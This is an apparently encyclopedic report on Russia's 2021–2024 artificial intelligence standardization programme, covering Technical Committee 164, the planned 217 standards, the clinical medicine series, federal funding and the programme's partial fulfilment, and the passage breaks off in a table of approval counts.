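# Russia's AI standardization programme for 2021–2024

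## What was the programme, and who drew it up?

Russia's long-term standardization programme for artificial intelligence (the Programme; in Russian, *Перспективная программа стандартизации*) was a plan to write 217 technical standards on AI between 2021 and 2024. Rosstandart, the Federal Agency for Technical Regulation and Metrology, approved it in December 2020, according to a TASS report carried in ICT.Moscow's *Rosstandart approved eight artificial intelligence standards* (2021). The drafting centred on Technical Committee 164 "Artificial Intelligence" (TC 164), a body of experts from universities, companies and state institutes that Rosstandart had set up in 2019. The Ministry of Economic Development was also involved, because it ran the federal project that was to pay for part of the work. The figure of 217 counts all planned standards, not just those budgeted for or in force.

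### What a Russian standard is

A technical standard fixes terms, requirements or test methods so that makers, buyers and inspectors use the same ones. In AI it might define "machine learning", prescribe a format for training data, or specify how to test a program that reads X-rays. The State Duma's *On Standardization in the Russian Federation* (Federal Law No. 162-FZ of 29 June 2015) governs how Russian bodies develop, approve, amend, withdraw and apply such documents. Companies follow a standard voluntarily unless a law or regulation refers to it or they have accepted it in a contract. Approving all 217 standards would therefore not, by itself, have obliged anyone to follow them.

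A voluntary AI standard could still acquire legal weight in two ways under the Russian government's *Concept for Developing the Regulation of Relations in Artificial Intelligence and Robotics Technologies* (2020), a policy paper covering the years to 2024. First, the government preferred not to write a single definition of AI into Russian law during that period, and proposed that particular laws take any terms they needed from standards. Second, it wanted conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a product meets a requirement, to stay voluntary except in exceptional cases. It ruled out any compulsory check before the relevant standards or other requirements existed, so a voluntary standard may make a later compulsory check possible.

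Russian standards come in several types, so any count of them depends on which types it includes. Rosstandart approves national standards (GOST R) for use in Russia. It approves preliminary standards (PNST) for a limited trial period, then converts them into national standards, extends them or drops them. Interstate standards (GOST, without the R) are adopted jointly by members of the standards council of the Commonwealth of Independent States, an association of former Soviet republics. Standartinform, the state enterprise that publishes Russian standards, reported from an industry conference in Nizhny Novgorod in June 2021 that its deputy head, A. V. Ivanov, expected newer and lighter document types, such as technical specifications and reports, to bring innovations into use faster (Standartinform, 2021).

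A developer, usually an institute, university or company, writes a first draft of a standard and puts it out for comment. The developer then revises it into a final draft, the members of the technical committee review that draft, and Rosstandart approves the result. The time this takes varies considerably. Yuri Khokhlov, who chairs TC 164's subcommittee on data, listed target dates for four drafts in his slides (Khokhlov (2020), in *On the Activities of SC 02 "Data" of TC 164 and Plans for 2020–2021*). The first draft of a standard on security and privacy in big-data systems, adapted from an international text, was due on 1 September 2020, the final draft on 15 December 2021 and approval a year after that. A standard on data sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers experiment with data, was to go through the whole process in seven months, from October 2021 to May 2022.

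A "final" draft is still some way from being a standard. Yakov Shpunt reported in the trade publication ComNews (*Standards for AI in the Final Stage*) that when TC 164 published final versions of ten AI standards, it sent two of them, both on terminology, to its members for further expert review.

Each draft must also be included in the national standardization programme, Rosstandart's annual list of drafting work. A multi-year programme sets out topics for a whole field and assigns them to future years, but listing a topic does not by itself open a drafting project. An entry in the AI Programme is therefore best read as a statement of intent, which the planners could still revise before it reached an annual list. Russian planners have since drawn up multi-year programmes for smart buildings (2023–2030) and for the software and hardware of critical information infrastructure (2024–2028).

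### Technical Committee 164

Rosstandart created TC 164 by Order No. 1732 of 25 July 2019, and the committee first met on 6 August. Its chairman, Sergey Garbuk of HSE University in Moscow, presented the arrangements in TC 164's slide deck *Technical Committee for Standardization TC 164 "Artificial Intelligence"* (2019). The Russian Venture Company, a state-owned investment firm, became the committee's secretariat. The executive secretary, A. A. Lobunov, came from the Kurchatov Institute, a state research centre.

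From its first day, TC 164 has served as the Russian counterpart, or "mirror", of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), the AI subcommittee that the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission run together. It acts as Russia's permanent national body in SC 42 and votes on its drafts. The decision to found SC 42 was made at a meeting in Vladivostok in October 2017. In 2019 Russia took part in SC 42 but led none of its working groups, whose convenors came from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan, China, Germany and South Korea.

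Garbuk modelled the Russian committee, TC 164, on the international one, SC 42, with some changes. Both had working groups on foundational standards and on big data. TC 164 renamed SC 42's "trustworthiness" group "quality of AI systems" and its "use cases and applications" group "applied technologies". SC 42's fifth group covered computational methods, while TC 164's covered AI in education. Garbuk expected subcommittees to replace TC 164's groups by 2021, including separate ones for education, transport, medicine and security.

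That happened in part. The big-data group, led by Moscow State University, started in September 2019 with 15 organizations and 32 experts. On 20 August 2020 Rosstandart ordered that a subcommittee on data be created, and by that autumn, Khokhlov reported, it had 37 organizations and 77 experts. In March 2022 the committee prepared to wind up the remaining four working groups to comply with a newer standard on how technical committees are organized. The Institute of the Information Society (2022), a member organization whose board Khokhlov chairs, named three subcommittees, on health care, data and transport, in its account of the March meeting. It did not list education or security, which Garbuk had also had in mind. TC 164 as a whole had 63 member organizations at the end of 2022, according to the institute's *IIS took an active part in the work of the Technical committee* (2023).

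AI overlaps with the work of older committees, and Garbuk listed nine that TC 164 would have to coordinate with, including those for information technology, cryptography, biometrics, data protection and health informatics. Two years later, Ivanov of Standartinform also argued that committees need to coordinate with each other because AI is in demand in so many industries.

The group at the centre was nevertheless small. HSE University employed the committee's chairman and used federal money to develop two of the four drafts in Khokhlov's table. In April 2021 the university signed a cooperation agreement with Standartinform, partly to increase the "applied significance" of work under the Programme (Standartinform 2021). Later that year Garbuk and Anton Shalaev, the head of Rosstandart, wrote an article together, *The Prospective Structure of National Standards in Artificial Intelligence* (Garbuk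 and Shalaev 2021). Such overlap is common in standards work, where the people who know a subject tend to write its rules. But it means that the Programme's planners, some of its drafters and people at the agency that approved it were close colleagues, which matters when they assess their own results.

### From the 2019 decree to approval

TC 164 was set up eleven weeks before President Vladimir Putin approved Russia's national AI strategy on 10 October 2019 by Decree No. 490, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation*. In the same decree, Putin gave the government until 15 December 2019 to approve a federal project called "Artificial Intelligence" as an addition to the national programme "Digital Economy".

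The strategy mentions standards in two places. The tasks for software development (paragraph 34) include common standards for security, including fault tolerance, and for compatibility between programs, along with agreed criteria and test environments for comparing programs. The tasks for regulation (paragraph 49) include unified systems of standardization and conformity assessment, international cooperation on standards, and the opportunity to certify AI products. Neither paragraph specifies a number of standards, sets out a multi-year plan or mentions TC 164, so the strategy provided a mandate for standardization but left its form to others.

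Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed the Concept on AI and robotics on 19 August 2020. It made a national system of AI standardization and conformity assessment one of three tasks of regulation. Russia already had a number of technical standards for robotics, but according to the government, technical rules for AI were only beginning to take shape. On 27 August, more than eight months after the deadline in Putin's decree, the presidium of the government's commission on digital development approved the federal project's passport, the document that sets a project's targets, yearly results and budget.

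The Government Commission on Digital Development's *Passport of the Federal Project "Artificial Intelligence"* (2020) lists the Programme by name. It schedules the Programme's development and approval for 2021, subject to the consent of the Ministry of Economic Development, with updates from 2022 onwards if necessary. TC 164 was to report annually to the ministry and Rosstandart on the standards and the Programme. The passport also sets targets and a budget for writing standards. Deputy Minister of Economic Development Oksana Tarasenko headed the federal project, and Rustam Tikhonov, director of the ministry's department for strategic development and innovation, was its administrator. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko supervised it.

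The Programme was approved early, before the federal project formally began on 1 January 2021. In ICT.Moscow's *Results of 2020* (2020), a round-up of interviews dated 28 December 2020, both Tikhonov and Garbuk speak of it as already approved. TASS attributed the approval to Rosstandart, while Tikhonov's words, "we have approved", might suggest that the ministry approved it. The two statements are consistent if the procedure followed the passport, with the ministry giving its consent and the agency its approval.

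### The official reasons

Garbuk had argued for AI standards at the committee's first meeting, more than a year before the Programme existed. He named three problems that held AI back in Russia and attributed them all to gaps in technical rules. People did not trust AI systems because nobody guaranteed their quality or could follow their reasoning. There was no standard procedure for comparing a system's performance with that of another system or a skilled human. And without common data formats, developers had trouble fitting AI into existing information systems.

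Much of Garbuk's argument concerns the second of these, measurement. He contrasted two ways of earning trust in an AI system. One is to show that the development process was transparent, explainable and robust, as in a 2018 IBM proposal that developers publish a declaration of conformity for their systems. The other is to test the result. In his scheme, assessors give the same test data to a qualified human operator and to the AI system, use the operator's score to set the required level, and issue a certificate if the system reaches it. On this view, a system deserves trust if it performs the task at or above the required level, creates no unacceptable danger to users, bystanders or the environment, and does both with a stated probability across all the conditions in which people will use it. Garbuk was thinking mainly of medical diagnosis, driverless transport and security systems, where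 errors can kill people.

A scheme like this needs a separate standard for nearly every task, because the test data and human benchmark for reading X-rays can't be used to judge a driverless car. This partly explains why the list grew so long. Garbuk also cited American practice, which divides standards into "horizontal" ones that apply across all sectors and "vertical" ones for a single sector. In Russia these are called foundational and sectoral standards. He noted that in the United States private organizations write most standards by consensus, while federal agencies contribute requirements and expertise. Russia followed the American division more closely than the American method of writing standards, since federal money was to pay for all four of the drafts in Khokhlov's table.

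By December 2020 the emphasis had shifted somewhat towards business. Tikhonov told ICT.Moscow that the purpose of the standards was "not to create problems for business" but to align companies' approaches to AI development, reduce their costs, and protect citizens' safety and rights. Garbuk described the Programme as support for developing and applying AI in fields such as public administration, health care, transport, industry and education. In May 2021 TASS described the 217 standards more narrowly, as regulating the safety of AI systems for people and the environment. Safety was certainly one of the aims, but Garbuk's description is the better guide, since he chaired the committee and spoke of general-purpose standards and of standards for measurement in particular industries.

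Garbuk expected the leading Russian developers to drive standardization out of self-interest, even though companies may ignore the standards. In transport and health care, they could not get past regulatory barriers without giving the public some guarantee of safety, and uniform measurements would let them compare their products objectively with those of competitors. He also hoped that standards would ease the conflict between information security rules and developers' need for data. Garbuk's 2019 slides show Sberbank, a state-controlled bank, as responsible for the federal project's action plan. Andrey Neznamov of Sberbank saw technical standards as an alternative or a supplement to legislation, suited to details that would be impractical to write into a statute.

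These arguments are reasonable and fit the government's preference for light regulation, but they all depend on companies wanting the standards, which in December 2020 was a forecast. Neznamov thought it would be 2021 or 2022 before anyone could show which standards existed and what they were for.

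## Which standards did it plan?

The Programme included 217 standards in total, according to a TASS report carried by ICT.Moscow, but the report gives no breakdown. One may appear in the Programme's own text or in Garbuk and Shalaev's 2021 article on the structure of national AI standards, but public summaries of the Programme do not include it. The exact split between national and interstate standards, and between foundational and sectoral ones, therefore remains unknown.

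Two working lists from the period contain only national standards. One has the ten drafts that Khokhlov scheduled for the data subcommittee in October 2020, and the other is a plan for health care with 42 entries. Neither list is the Programme, so neither shows how many standards the Programme planned.

### What the two layers do

Foundational standards set out definitions and methods that each sector would otherwise have to work out for itself, such as what counts as an AI system or how to organize a test. Sectoral standards build on these with requirements for one field, such as who may run a trial or what the test data must contain.

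Terminology was an early concern. According to Shpunt, many experts saw the lack of accepted standards, even for terms, as one of the main obstacles to AI development. TC 164 published ten final drafts together, three on basic terms and definitions and seven on medical technology.

GOST R 59898-2021, a foundational standard on assessing the quality of AI systems, took effect on 1 March 2022. According to iot.ru (2022), it contains requirements for the test programme and the quality of development, provisions for setting up an expert group, and metrics. It also describes artificial intelligence as a technical system's ability to imitate human cognitive functions, including learning by itself and finding solutions without a preset algorithm. Because the government preferred to leave such definitions to standards, this wording could appear in particular laws.

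Buryaga, Djuzhoma and Artemenko (2025), in *Shaping Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Model*, give GOST R 59276-2020 as their example of a universally applicable standard. It sets out general provisions on ways of ensuring trust in AI systems, and it predates the Programme's period, so the planners could build on it. A standard this broad can't sensibly fix one acceptable error rate for every kind of system, so setting those rates is left to sectoral standards.

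A draft standard on the ethics of AI in health care shows how standards for one sector build on general ones. Ignatev (2024), of HSE University, listed the draft's normative references, the other standards needed to apply it, in slides for a meeting at Moscow State University. These references include GOST R 59276 on trust and GOST R 59277 on the classification of AI systems. The drafters, at Moscow's Center for Diagnostics and Telemedicine Technologies, could therefore use existing standards for both subjects and concentrate on medicine. One provision requires medical workers in the relevant speciality to take part in developing any system meant for their use.

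Ignatev also sorted risks according to who is affected when an AI system does not function correctly. Danger to life, health or the environment concerns everyone. Breaches of ethical norms concern society, and threats to information security concern both society and state regulators. Uncertain performance that endangers nobody concerns buyers and developers, because it determines whether a product is usable and competitive. This scheme helps explain why trust needed a common treatment. A foundational standard can cover all these risks, while a sectoral one can concentrate on those that dominate in its field.

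Ignatev's diagram of the national set of standards shows data as a separate block beside the cross-sector and sectoral standards. The whole set is meant to provide requirements for the data and for the hardware and software used to build trusted AI, along with uniform procedures for assessing the quality of applied systems.

### The clinical medicine series

The standards series "Artificial Intelligence Systems in Clinical Medicine" is based on the results of Moscow's experiment on the use of computer vision in radiology, according to RUSSOFT's *Moscow AI-Based Solutions Included in National Standards for Clinical Medicine* (2022). Rosstandart approved the first standards in the series on 6 December 2021.

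The fullest account comes from staff of the Moscow centre that drafted it, Zinchenko, Khoruzhaya and colleagues (2021), in *Standardization in regulating artificial intelligence systems in Russian healthcare*. TC 164's health-care subcommittee began work on seven parts in 2020:

- Part 1: clinical trials
- Part 2: technical tests
- Part 3: managing changes in systems with adaptive algorithms
- Part 4: evaluating and monitoring operating parameters
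- Part 5: data sets for training and testing
- Part 6: general requirements for operation
- Part 7: life-cycle processes

The series follows the steps by which a medical product reaches the market. The Ministry of Health puts AI software in the third, high-risk class of medical software, and developers have to register it as a medical device. The system first undergoes technical tests, in which examiners study the manufacturer's documents, run or check tests designed for that system, and verify that it complies with standards on safety, quality and risk management. If it passes, it goes on to clinical trials. Only licensed medical organizations on the register of Roszdravnadzor, the federal health-care regulator, may conduct these trials.

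Clinical evaluation then has three components. Evaluators look for a scientifically valid link between the program's results and its medical purpose. They check that it processes input data accurately, reproducibly and reliably. They also establish whether its output is clinically meaningful when doctors use it as intended. The main measures include sensitivity, the share of patients with a condition whom the program correctly flags, and specificity, the share of patients without it whom the program correctly clears. Evaluators also use predictive values, the shares of positive and negative findings that are correct.

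Part 5 covers the data behind those measures. The process starts with setting goals and obtaining approval from an ethics committee. The team preparing the data set then arranges access, collects the data, removes patients' identities, structures and filters the records, annotates them, and organizes storage. The standard also covers quality control and state registration of the finished data set, and its annexes list metadata. A foundational standard could ask for good data in general terms, but ethics approval and the removal of patients' identities are included because the data are medical records.

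Zinchenko and colleagues report that in October 2020 a plenary session unanimously agreed to develop an international standard on the clinical evaluation of AI medical software, the subject of Part 1. The Russian subcommittee's experts had proposed it, and the work was assigned to ISO/TC 215, the ISO committee on health informatics, together with SC 42. Zinchenko and colleagues also write that ISO recognizes Russia's experience as the best, but they are describing their own drafts, and an agreement to begin an ISO project doesn't establish that claim.

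The series soon grew beyond seven parts. In March 2022 RUSSOFT counted four adopted standards and seven in development, and two years later Ignatev said the series had 11. He also listed ten standards for education, eight for transport and seven for remote sensing of the Earth.

Health care had a long-term plan before the Programme existed. According to Zinchenko and colleagues, Rosstandart adopted a standardization programme for 2020–2027 in February 2020, and the subcommittee expected to write about 50 standards under it. Their chart of that plan shows 42 planned standards, all national.

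| Area of the 2020–2027 health plan | Planned standards |
|---|---|
| General requirements, including tests, terms and ethics | 11 |
| Radiation diagnostics | 1 |
| Functional diagnostics | 3 |
| Remote monitoring of patients | 3 |
| Histology | 1 |
| Decision support for doctors | 1 |
| Image reconstruction | 1 |
| Big data | 4 |
| Analytics and forecasting | 3 |
| Educational programmes | 1 |
| Metrological (measurement) standards | 13 |
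| Total | 42 |

The planners repeated the two-layer structure within medicine. They intended to write general requirements first, including a separate glossary and classification, and then standards for particular branches of medicine. If other sectors did the same, that would help explain a total as high as 217. It is unclear how many of the 42 entries made it into the Programme.

### Original standards and translations

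Some of the planned standards were Russian versions of international ones. The Programme included a national standard on managing big-data analytics, which Moscow State University's National Center for Digital Economy and the Institute of the Information Society translated from ISO/IEC 24668. According to the Institute's *In Russia, with the participation of IIS, a national standard*, the draft contains a reference model, which describes the processes an organization needs for big-data analytics, and an assessment model, which specialists use to judge how well the organization carries them out. The five categories of processes are relations with internal stakeholders, development of skills, data management, development of analytics, and integration of technology.

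The press service of the National Technological Initiative, a state technology programme that supported the project, said international standardization was "overtaking Russian" standardization. Translation would help to close the gap, it said, while keeping national and international texts in line. The Moscow State University centre also wrote original standards that took account of Russian practice, but the press service did not think this was always necessary. Some of the translated text also had Russian input, since Khokhlov's subcommittee was already taking part in SC 42's work on ISO/IEC 24668 in 2020.

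His schedule from that year shows both approaches. Five of the ten drafts correspond to international documents on big data: a vocabulary and four parts of the ISO/IEC 20547 series on reference architecture, which describes the components of a big-data system and how they fit together. The other five, which have no stated international source, cover data sandboxes, types of data processing, indicators of data quality, methods for evaluating algorithms, and the writing of technical specifications for big-data projects.

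A Russian standard's number does not always show whether it is based on an international standard. GOST R ISO/IEC 42001-2024, on AI management systems, and GOST R ISO/IEC 24029-2-2024, on assessing the robustness of neural networks, both include the international number. Buryaga and colleagues describe the latter as essentially an adapted translation. GOST R 71476-2024, on AI concepts and terminology, has an ordinary Russian number, but the catalogue entry in Gostinfo's *ГОСТ Р 71476-2024* (2024) links its requirements to ISO/IEC 22989:2022. This standard gave Russia an internationally derived AI vocabulary three years after GOST R 59898-2021 had defined AI.

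Borrowing also occurred outside the foundational layer. Buryaga and colleagues compare two 2024 standards on AI in road construction equipment. The standard on terms and definitions relies on Russian experience, while the one on usage scenarios also draws on international sources.

The Institute of the Information Society reported that developers wrote 46 draft standards at federal expense in 2022. Seven drew on international standards, 17 were original, and 22 were standards for measuring quality, with test data sets attached. These figures count drafts, not planned entries or standards in force, and one year's mix is not enough to estimate how the 217 divide.

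In June 2025 the head of Rosstandart told TASS that other countries had standardized the AI technologies themselves, whereas Russia had concentrated on verifying, testing and evaluating them for specific uses. This describes the programme's sectoral standards much better than its foundational ones. The 22 quality-measurement drafts and the clinical series fit his description, but the imported standards on vocabulary, management systems and neural networks do not. Buryaga and colleagues also conclude that Russian AI standardization generally follows international practice.

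Translation of international standards continued after the Programme's period ended. GOST R 72514-2026, on assessing an AI system's impact on individuals and social groups, is a Russian version of ISO/IEC 42005:2025 (IIS, *National standard GOST R 72514-2026, prepared by IIS, has been published*, 2026). The Institute of the Information Society (IIS) and Volgograd State University also translated ISO/IEC 12792:2025, which classifies the kinds of transparency an AI system can offer, as GOST R 72515-2026 (IIS, *National standard GOST R 72515-2026, prepared by Volgograd State University and IIS*, 2026). TC 164 submitted both Russian standards, which took effect on 1 May 2026.

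### Measuring AI, and measuring with AI

TC 164 calls the 22 drafts with test data "qualimetric", from qualimetry, the measurement of quality. They suit Garbuk's method of scoring AI systems against human operators, which is repeatable only if assessors have a fixed measure and fixed data. Two laboratories testing the same program may get different results if they use different X-rays or score the answers differently.

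If a fixed test is published, developers can raise a system's score by training it on the test cases, without making it any better at the task. In medicine, Zinchenko and colleagues separate the training and test data sets in their diagram of a system's life cycle, but this separation works only if developers cannot access the test set.

The Programme also included two projects that were to launch a set of national standards on AI-based measuring instruments and measuring systems, according to Pronin, Taymanov and Sapozhnikova (2023) of the Mendeleyev Institute for Metrology in St Petersburg. The planned standards concern quantities that depend on many parameters at once, such as the movement of a driverless vehicle, the condition of robotic equipment, a person's health, or a person's level of knowledge.

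Pronin and colleagues insist that such instruments remain subject to the usual official controls of type approval, verification and calibration. They also want instruments to check their own accuracy in service. For any future "strong" AI, meaning systems with broad, human-like abilities, they see a need for fairly regular retraining and for testing and validation of the results. These checks matter because a medical device, for example, is no longer quite the one that inspectors examined if its software keeps learning after approval.

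In October 2024 Rosstandart approved GOST R 71562-2024, which sets general requirements for the metrological support of AI-enabled measuring tools. It covers the same subject as the two projects, but Buryaga and colleagues list it without connecting it to them.

### The 2022 revision

TC 164 was already updating the Programme in its second year. The committee discussed the update at an online meeting on 3 March 2022, described in the Institute of the Information Society's *Yuri Hohlov and Valentin Padzhev participated in the IV extraordinary meeting*. By then it had formed working groups for health care, transport and education, each of which was to draw up a standards roadmap for its sector.

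The people reporting for these groups came from institutions in the sectors concerned. A. V. Vladzymyrskyy, deputy director of the Moscow centre behind the clinical series, reported on health care. S. V. Zhankaziev of the Russian University of Transport reported on transport, and V. A. Dziedik, first vice-rector of Volgograd State University, on education. Education was behind medicine, which already had its own series. Pavel Frolov, founder of the company Robbo, had said that the industry was waiting for a document on standard requirements for AI in education, and the Programme provided for one.

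By the end of 2022, the three draft roadmaps were ready and TC 164 had updated the Programme. The Institute of the Information Society listed 13 sections in the updated version. Six applied across sectors and covered cross-industry standards, data, information infrastructure, information security, quality, and use cases. Another six covered road transport, air transport, education, health care, industry, and construction. The remaining section covered measuring instruments.

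These 13 may not be the whole Programme. The list omits remote sensing, for example, although Ignatev counted a series of seven standards on that subject in March 2024. The status of the standards also varied by section. Buryaga and colleagues note that in 2022 Rosstandart issued several preliminary standards for air transport with three-year terms, including PNST 783-2022 on AI in civil aircraft navigation systems.

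It is unclear whether the revision changed the total of 217. The institute's account of the update gives no new total. The only later figure is "at least 111 standards", just over half the original number. It appears in *Regulatory*, a section of a development version of Russia's national AI portal with data from 2024. The revision may have shortened the list, or the portal's staff may have counted only the standards tied to the federal project, which they mention in the same sentence. The full count may also be higher, since 111 is given as a minimum. The figure of 217 is therefore safe to use for the plan that Rosstandart approved in December 2020, but not for the Programme after 2022.

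## Who paid for the standards, and how many did the budget promise?

In August 2020 the Russian government promised at least 111 AI standards, to be funded entirely from the federal budget. The promise is result 5.2 in the passport of the federal project "Artificial Intelligence". Four months later, the Programme listed 217 standards, about twice as many.

| Year | Standards promised ("approved and updated") | Federal money, thousand roubles |
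|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0 | 45,989.1 |
| 2022 | 32 | 65,410.1 |
| 2023 | 40 | 64,770.0 |
| 2024 | 39 | 65,617.8 |
| Total | 111 | 241,786.9 |

This works out at about 2.2 million roubles per promised standard, or roughly $29,000 at the March 2021 exchange rate. Standards took about 0.8% of the project's 29.41 billion roubles of federal money. The government set aside more for a publicity campaign to raise trust in AI (305 million roubles), and nearly four times as much for monitoring the project, running a national AI portal and related work (897 million). But standards were the only funded item under the project's task of building a system of AI regulation, as the other item, a schedule for drafting legislation, had a budget of zero.

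The government set the figure of 111 before Rosstandart approved the Programme, so it can't be a count of standards selected from the finished list. It is also the most likely source of the "at least 111 standards" on the national AI portal. The portal's figure is therefore poor evidence that the 2022 revision shortened the Programme.

### What "approved and updated" allows

Read literally, the target requires Rosstandart to both approve and update each standard, which makes little sense for a standard only a few months old. An official would more naturally count new standards and revisions of existing ones together. On that reading, fewer than 111 new standards could meet the target, and a standard approved in 2022 and revised in 2024 could count twice. Counting revisions is reasonable, since keeping AI standards current also takes expert work.

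The target's wording also leaves open which standards count. It does not distinguish between national and preliminary standards, so a document on a limited trial could count as much as a permanent one. Approval can come months before a standard takes effect, so the number approved may exceed the number in force. The target also does not require a standard to come from the Programme's list or to have federal funding, so officials could count one that a company wrote at its own expense. TC 164, which reviewed the drafts, also supplied the figures in its yearly reports.

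### Why 2021 had money but no standards

The passport lists tasks for 2021 besides approving standards, such as drawing up the Programme and helping to write international standards. But the Programme was ready before the year began, so these tasks probably do not account for most of the 46 million roubles.

Drafting time is a better explanation. Khokhlov's schedule shows that a draft can take many months or even years to reach approval, so many of the standards funded in 2021 would be approved in 2022 or later.

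Although the budget's figure for 2021 was zero, Rosstandart had already approved eight AI standards by the end of May, according to the TASS report carried by ICT.Moscow. The federal project was then five months old, so developers had probably begun most of them before its money became available.

### How the money reached the drafters

Nearly three-quarters of the project's planned federal money was to go out as subsidies, which the government pays to a particular organization under rules it must first adopt. The Russian Ministry of Economic Development's *Draft Resolutions have been Prepared Concerning the Allocation of 16.5 Billion Rubles* (2021) lists seven sets of draft rules, covering pilot projects, small businesses, hackathons and lectures, publicity, training, research centres, and the centre that monitored the project. The passport schedules subsidy resolutions only for these seven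 results. Standards are not among them, so the money for standards probably went out through state contracts, in which an agency buys work from a developer.

HSE University (the Higher School of Economics) was to develop AI standards with a budget of over 100 million roubles, according to Russian Search News, which credits the news site rusbase.ru. The first standards were due by the end of 2021, and the final versions of more than 70 were due by the end of October 2022. They were to cover the use of AI in areas including communication networks, video analytics, archives, alcohol control and the property market.

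This account is second-hand and gives no contract number, customer or final price. Rosstandart is the most likely customer because the account quotes it on the benefits of standardization, but that is not proof. The 70 "final versions" were drafts to be delivered, not standards in force.

Even so, both numbers are close to those in the passport, which allocates a total of 111.4 million roubles for 2021 and 2022 and sets a combined target of 72 standards for 2022 and 2023. If this is more than coincidence, the government used the first two years' money to order the drafts for the first two years that had targets, which would also explain why 2021 had a budget but no standards.

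The Institute of the Information Society names eight organizations besides HSE University that took part in the federally funded drafting in 2022. They may have worked as the university's subcontractors or under their own contracts.

In June 2022 HSE University also prepared to monitor the federal project. Its *Concept of the National Centre for AI Development* (2022), attached to the minutes of its academic council, describes a centre of 36 staff that would take over from the project's existing monitoring centre at the government's Analytical Center. The new centre would monitor the project's main activities, calculate its indicators, and include a group for financial monitoring and reporting.

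Under this arrangement, HSE University would draft standards with federal funding, employ the chairman of the committee that reported on them, and house the project's monitor. The concept required the Ministry of Economic Development to confirm how much of its yearly plan the centre had carried out. This outside check covered only the centre's own work, so someone outside the university would still need to verify the number of standards.

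### What a standard cost

Dividing the whole budget by the minimum target gives an average of 2.2 million roubles per standard, which is probably more than a typical draft cost to write. HSE University's reported job works out at roughly 1.4 million roubles per standard. The average for 2022 is almost the same if that year's entire allocation went on the 46 drafts that developers wrote at federal expense.

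A later tender in another field had a similar price. *Unified standards for microelectronics manufacturers are being developed in Russia* (www1.ru, 2024) reports that in 2024 a centre at MIET, a Moscow university specializing in electronics, offered 26 million roubles for at least 20 standards on equipment for making microelectronics. That is at most 1.3 million roubles each, before adjusting for three years of inflation. By this comparison the AI drafts were not unusually expensive, although the final contract may have been for less than the tender's maximum price.

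Averages also don't show the large differences in cost between documents. Collecting and labelling medical images for a test data set, for instance, presumably costs far more than adapting an international vocabulary.

If the first two years' money paid for 72 standards, the remaining 130.4 million roubles had to cover only 39 more, at 3.3 million roubles each, more than double the earlier rate. Perhaps the later standards needed more data, or the money also covered revisions and drafts beyond the minimum. The passport doesn't break down each year's sum by type of work, so it doesn't show the reason.

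These calculations all use planned sums, and actual payments could differ. For example, the passport allotted 947 million roubles of federal money to AI research centres in 2021, but according to HSE University's concept, they received just over 901 million in state support, about 5% less. It is unclear how much the government spent on standards or whether it later changed the allocation.

The federal project has continued past its original term. The draft federal budget for 2027–2029 provides more than 35 billion roubles for it, according to RIA Novosti's *Over 35 billion roubles for the "Artificial Intelligence" project* (2026). That is close to 12 billion a year, compared with an average of about 7.4 billion under the 2020 passport. It is unclear from the total how much, if any, is for standards.

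### Who paid for the drafts of 2022

Developers prepared 54 draft national standards in 2022, according to the Institute of the Information Society, which drew on TC 164's annual report. The federal budget paid for 46 of them, or 85%, and organizations paid for the other eight themselves.

| How the organization's drafting was funded | Organizations |
|---|---|
| Federal budget only | Volgograd State University; St. Petersburg State Electrotechnical University "LETI"; Sechenov First Moscow State Medical University; Moscow State University of Geodesy and Cartography; Artificial Intelligence Agency; NNK Consulting |
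| Own funds only | Yandex; ITMO University; Omsk State University; RUSSOFT; GLONASS/GNSS-Forum Association; Ar Soft |
| Both | HSE University; Moscow State University's National Center for Digital Economy; Institute of the Information Society |

The eight self-funded drafts came from nine organizations, so at least some of them worked together. The institute does not say which organizations worked on which drafts, and it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

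In 2022, the state paid for more than five drafts for every one that organizations funded themselves. Four of the nine self-funding organizations were universities or university centres, but Yandex, one of Russia's largest technology companies, and RUSSOFT, an association of software companies, also paid for drafting. These figures only modestly support Garbuk's expectation that leading developers would drive standardization out of self-interest.

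Companies could also take part without appearing in these figures, which cover a single year. Cognitive Pilot, a subsidiary of Sber (formerly Sberbank) and the Cognitive Technologies group, makes AI systems for robotic farm machinery. According to AgroXXI, it worked with HSE University to write GOST R 59920-2021, on the operational safety of automated steering for such machinery. The company had an interest in the subject, but it is unclear from AgroXXI's report who paid.

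A manufacturer can write useful safety requirements because it knows how its machines fail, but it also has a reason to favour requirements that its own products already meet. Other members of TC 164 are supposed to catch this bias in review, which works best when they include competitors or customers who know the technology equally well.

### Planned standards that had no budget

The Programme planned 217 standards and the budget promised 111, which leaves about 106 without money under result 5.2. The actual number is higher if revisions or documents from outside the Programme counted towards the target, and lower if the money covered more than 111 standards.

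The government's budget probably could have stretched somewhat, but at 1.4 million roubles per draft, all of it would have paid for only about 170 of the 217 drafts. All 217 would have cost around 304 million roubles, some 62 million more than the government had set aside, not counting revisions.

Organizations were unlikely to close the gap with their own money at the 2022 rate. Eight self-funded drafts a year would make 32 over four years, less than a third of the 106, though one year is weak evidence for a rate.

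Other public money may have helped. The passport's measures for bringing AI into health care include developing standards for its use, to be funded through government departments' own digital programmes, but it gives no sum. The clinical medicine series came from a centre that belongs to Moscow's health department. The Institute of the Information Society does not name that centre among those that wrote drafts in 2022 with either federal money or their own funds. The centre may have done its drafting earlier, or the city may have paid. The National Technological Initiative supported the developers of the Programme's big-data standard, which is based on ISO/IEC 24668.

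A planned standard outside the federal allocation therefore needed a sponsor. A company that sells automated tractors can gain from a safety standard that reassures its customers. Few companies have the same reason to pay for a general method of measuring data quality, because every developer could use it for free. Public money is most useful for such general standards, but the passport's target counts all standards equally. Officials who needed 40 approvals in a year would have met the target fastest with the cheapest and easiest documents.

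The Programme could also grow without a bigger budget, because adding a topic would not by itself bring money to write the standard. At TC 164's meeting in December 2022, where members discussed updating the Programme, the state Institute of Standardization proposed work on AI in instruments that measure the properties of 3D-printed products, Standartinform reported.

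## How much of the programme was fulfilled?

Rosstandart had approved about 150 AI standards by mid-2025, but there appears to be no public count of how many of these were among the 217 listed in the Programme. The known figures are running totals that officials and experts gave in passing, and they differ in what they include.

One of the most useful sources is *Artificial Intelligence in Business Process Modeling*, a conference paper by Skornyakova (2025) of the Baltic State Technical University in St Petersburg. It cites the list of AI standards on Rosstandart's website as it stood on 13 October 2025.

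| Date | Figure | Who counted | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 8 | Head of Rosstandart | The "first" AI standards approved |
| 2022 | 40 | TC 164 | New approvals: 26 national, 14 preliminary |
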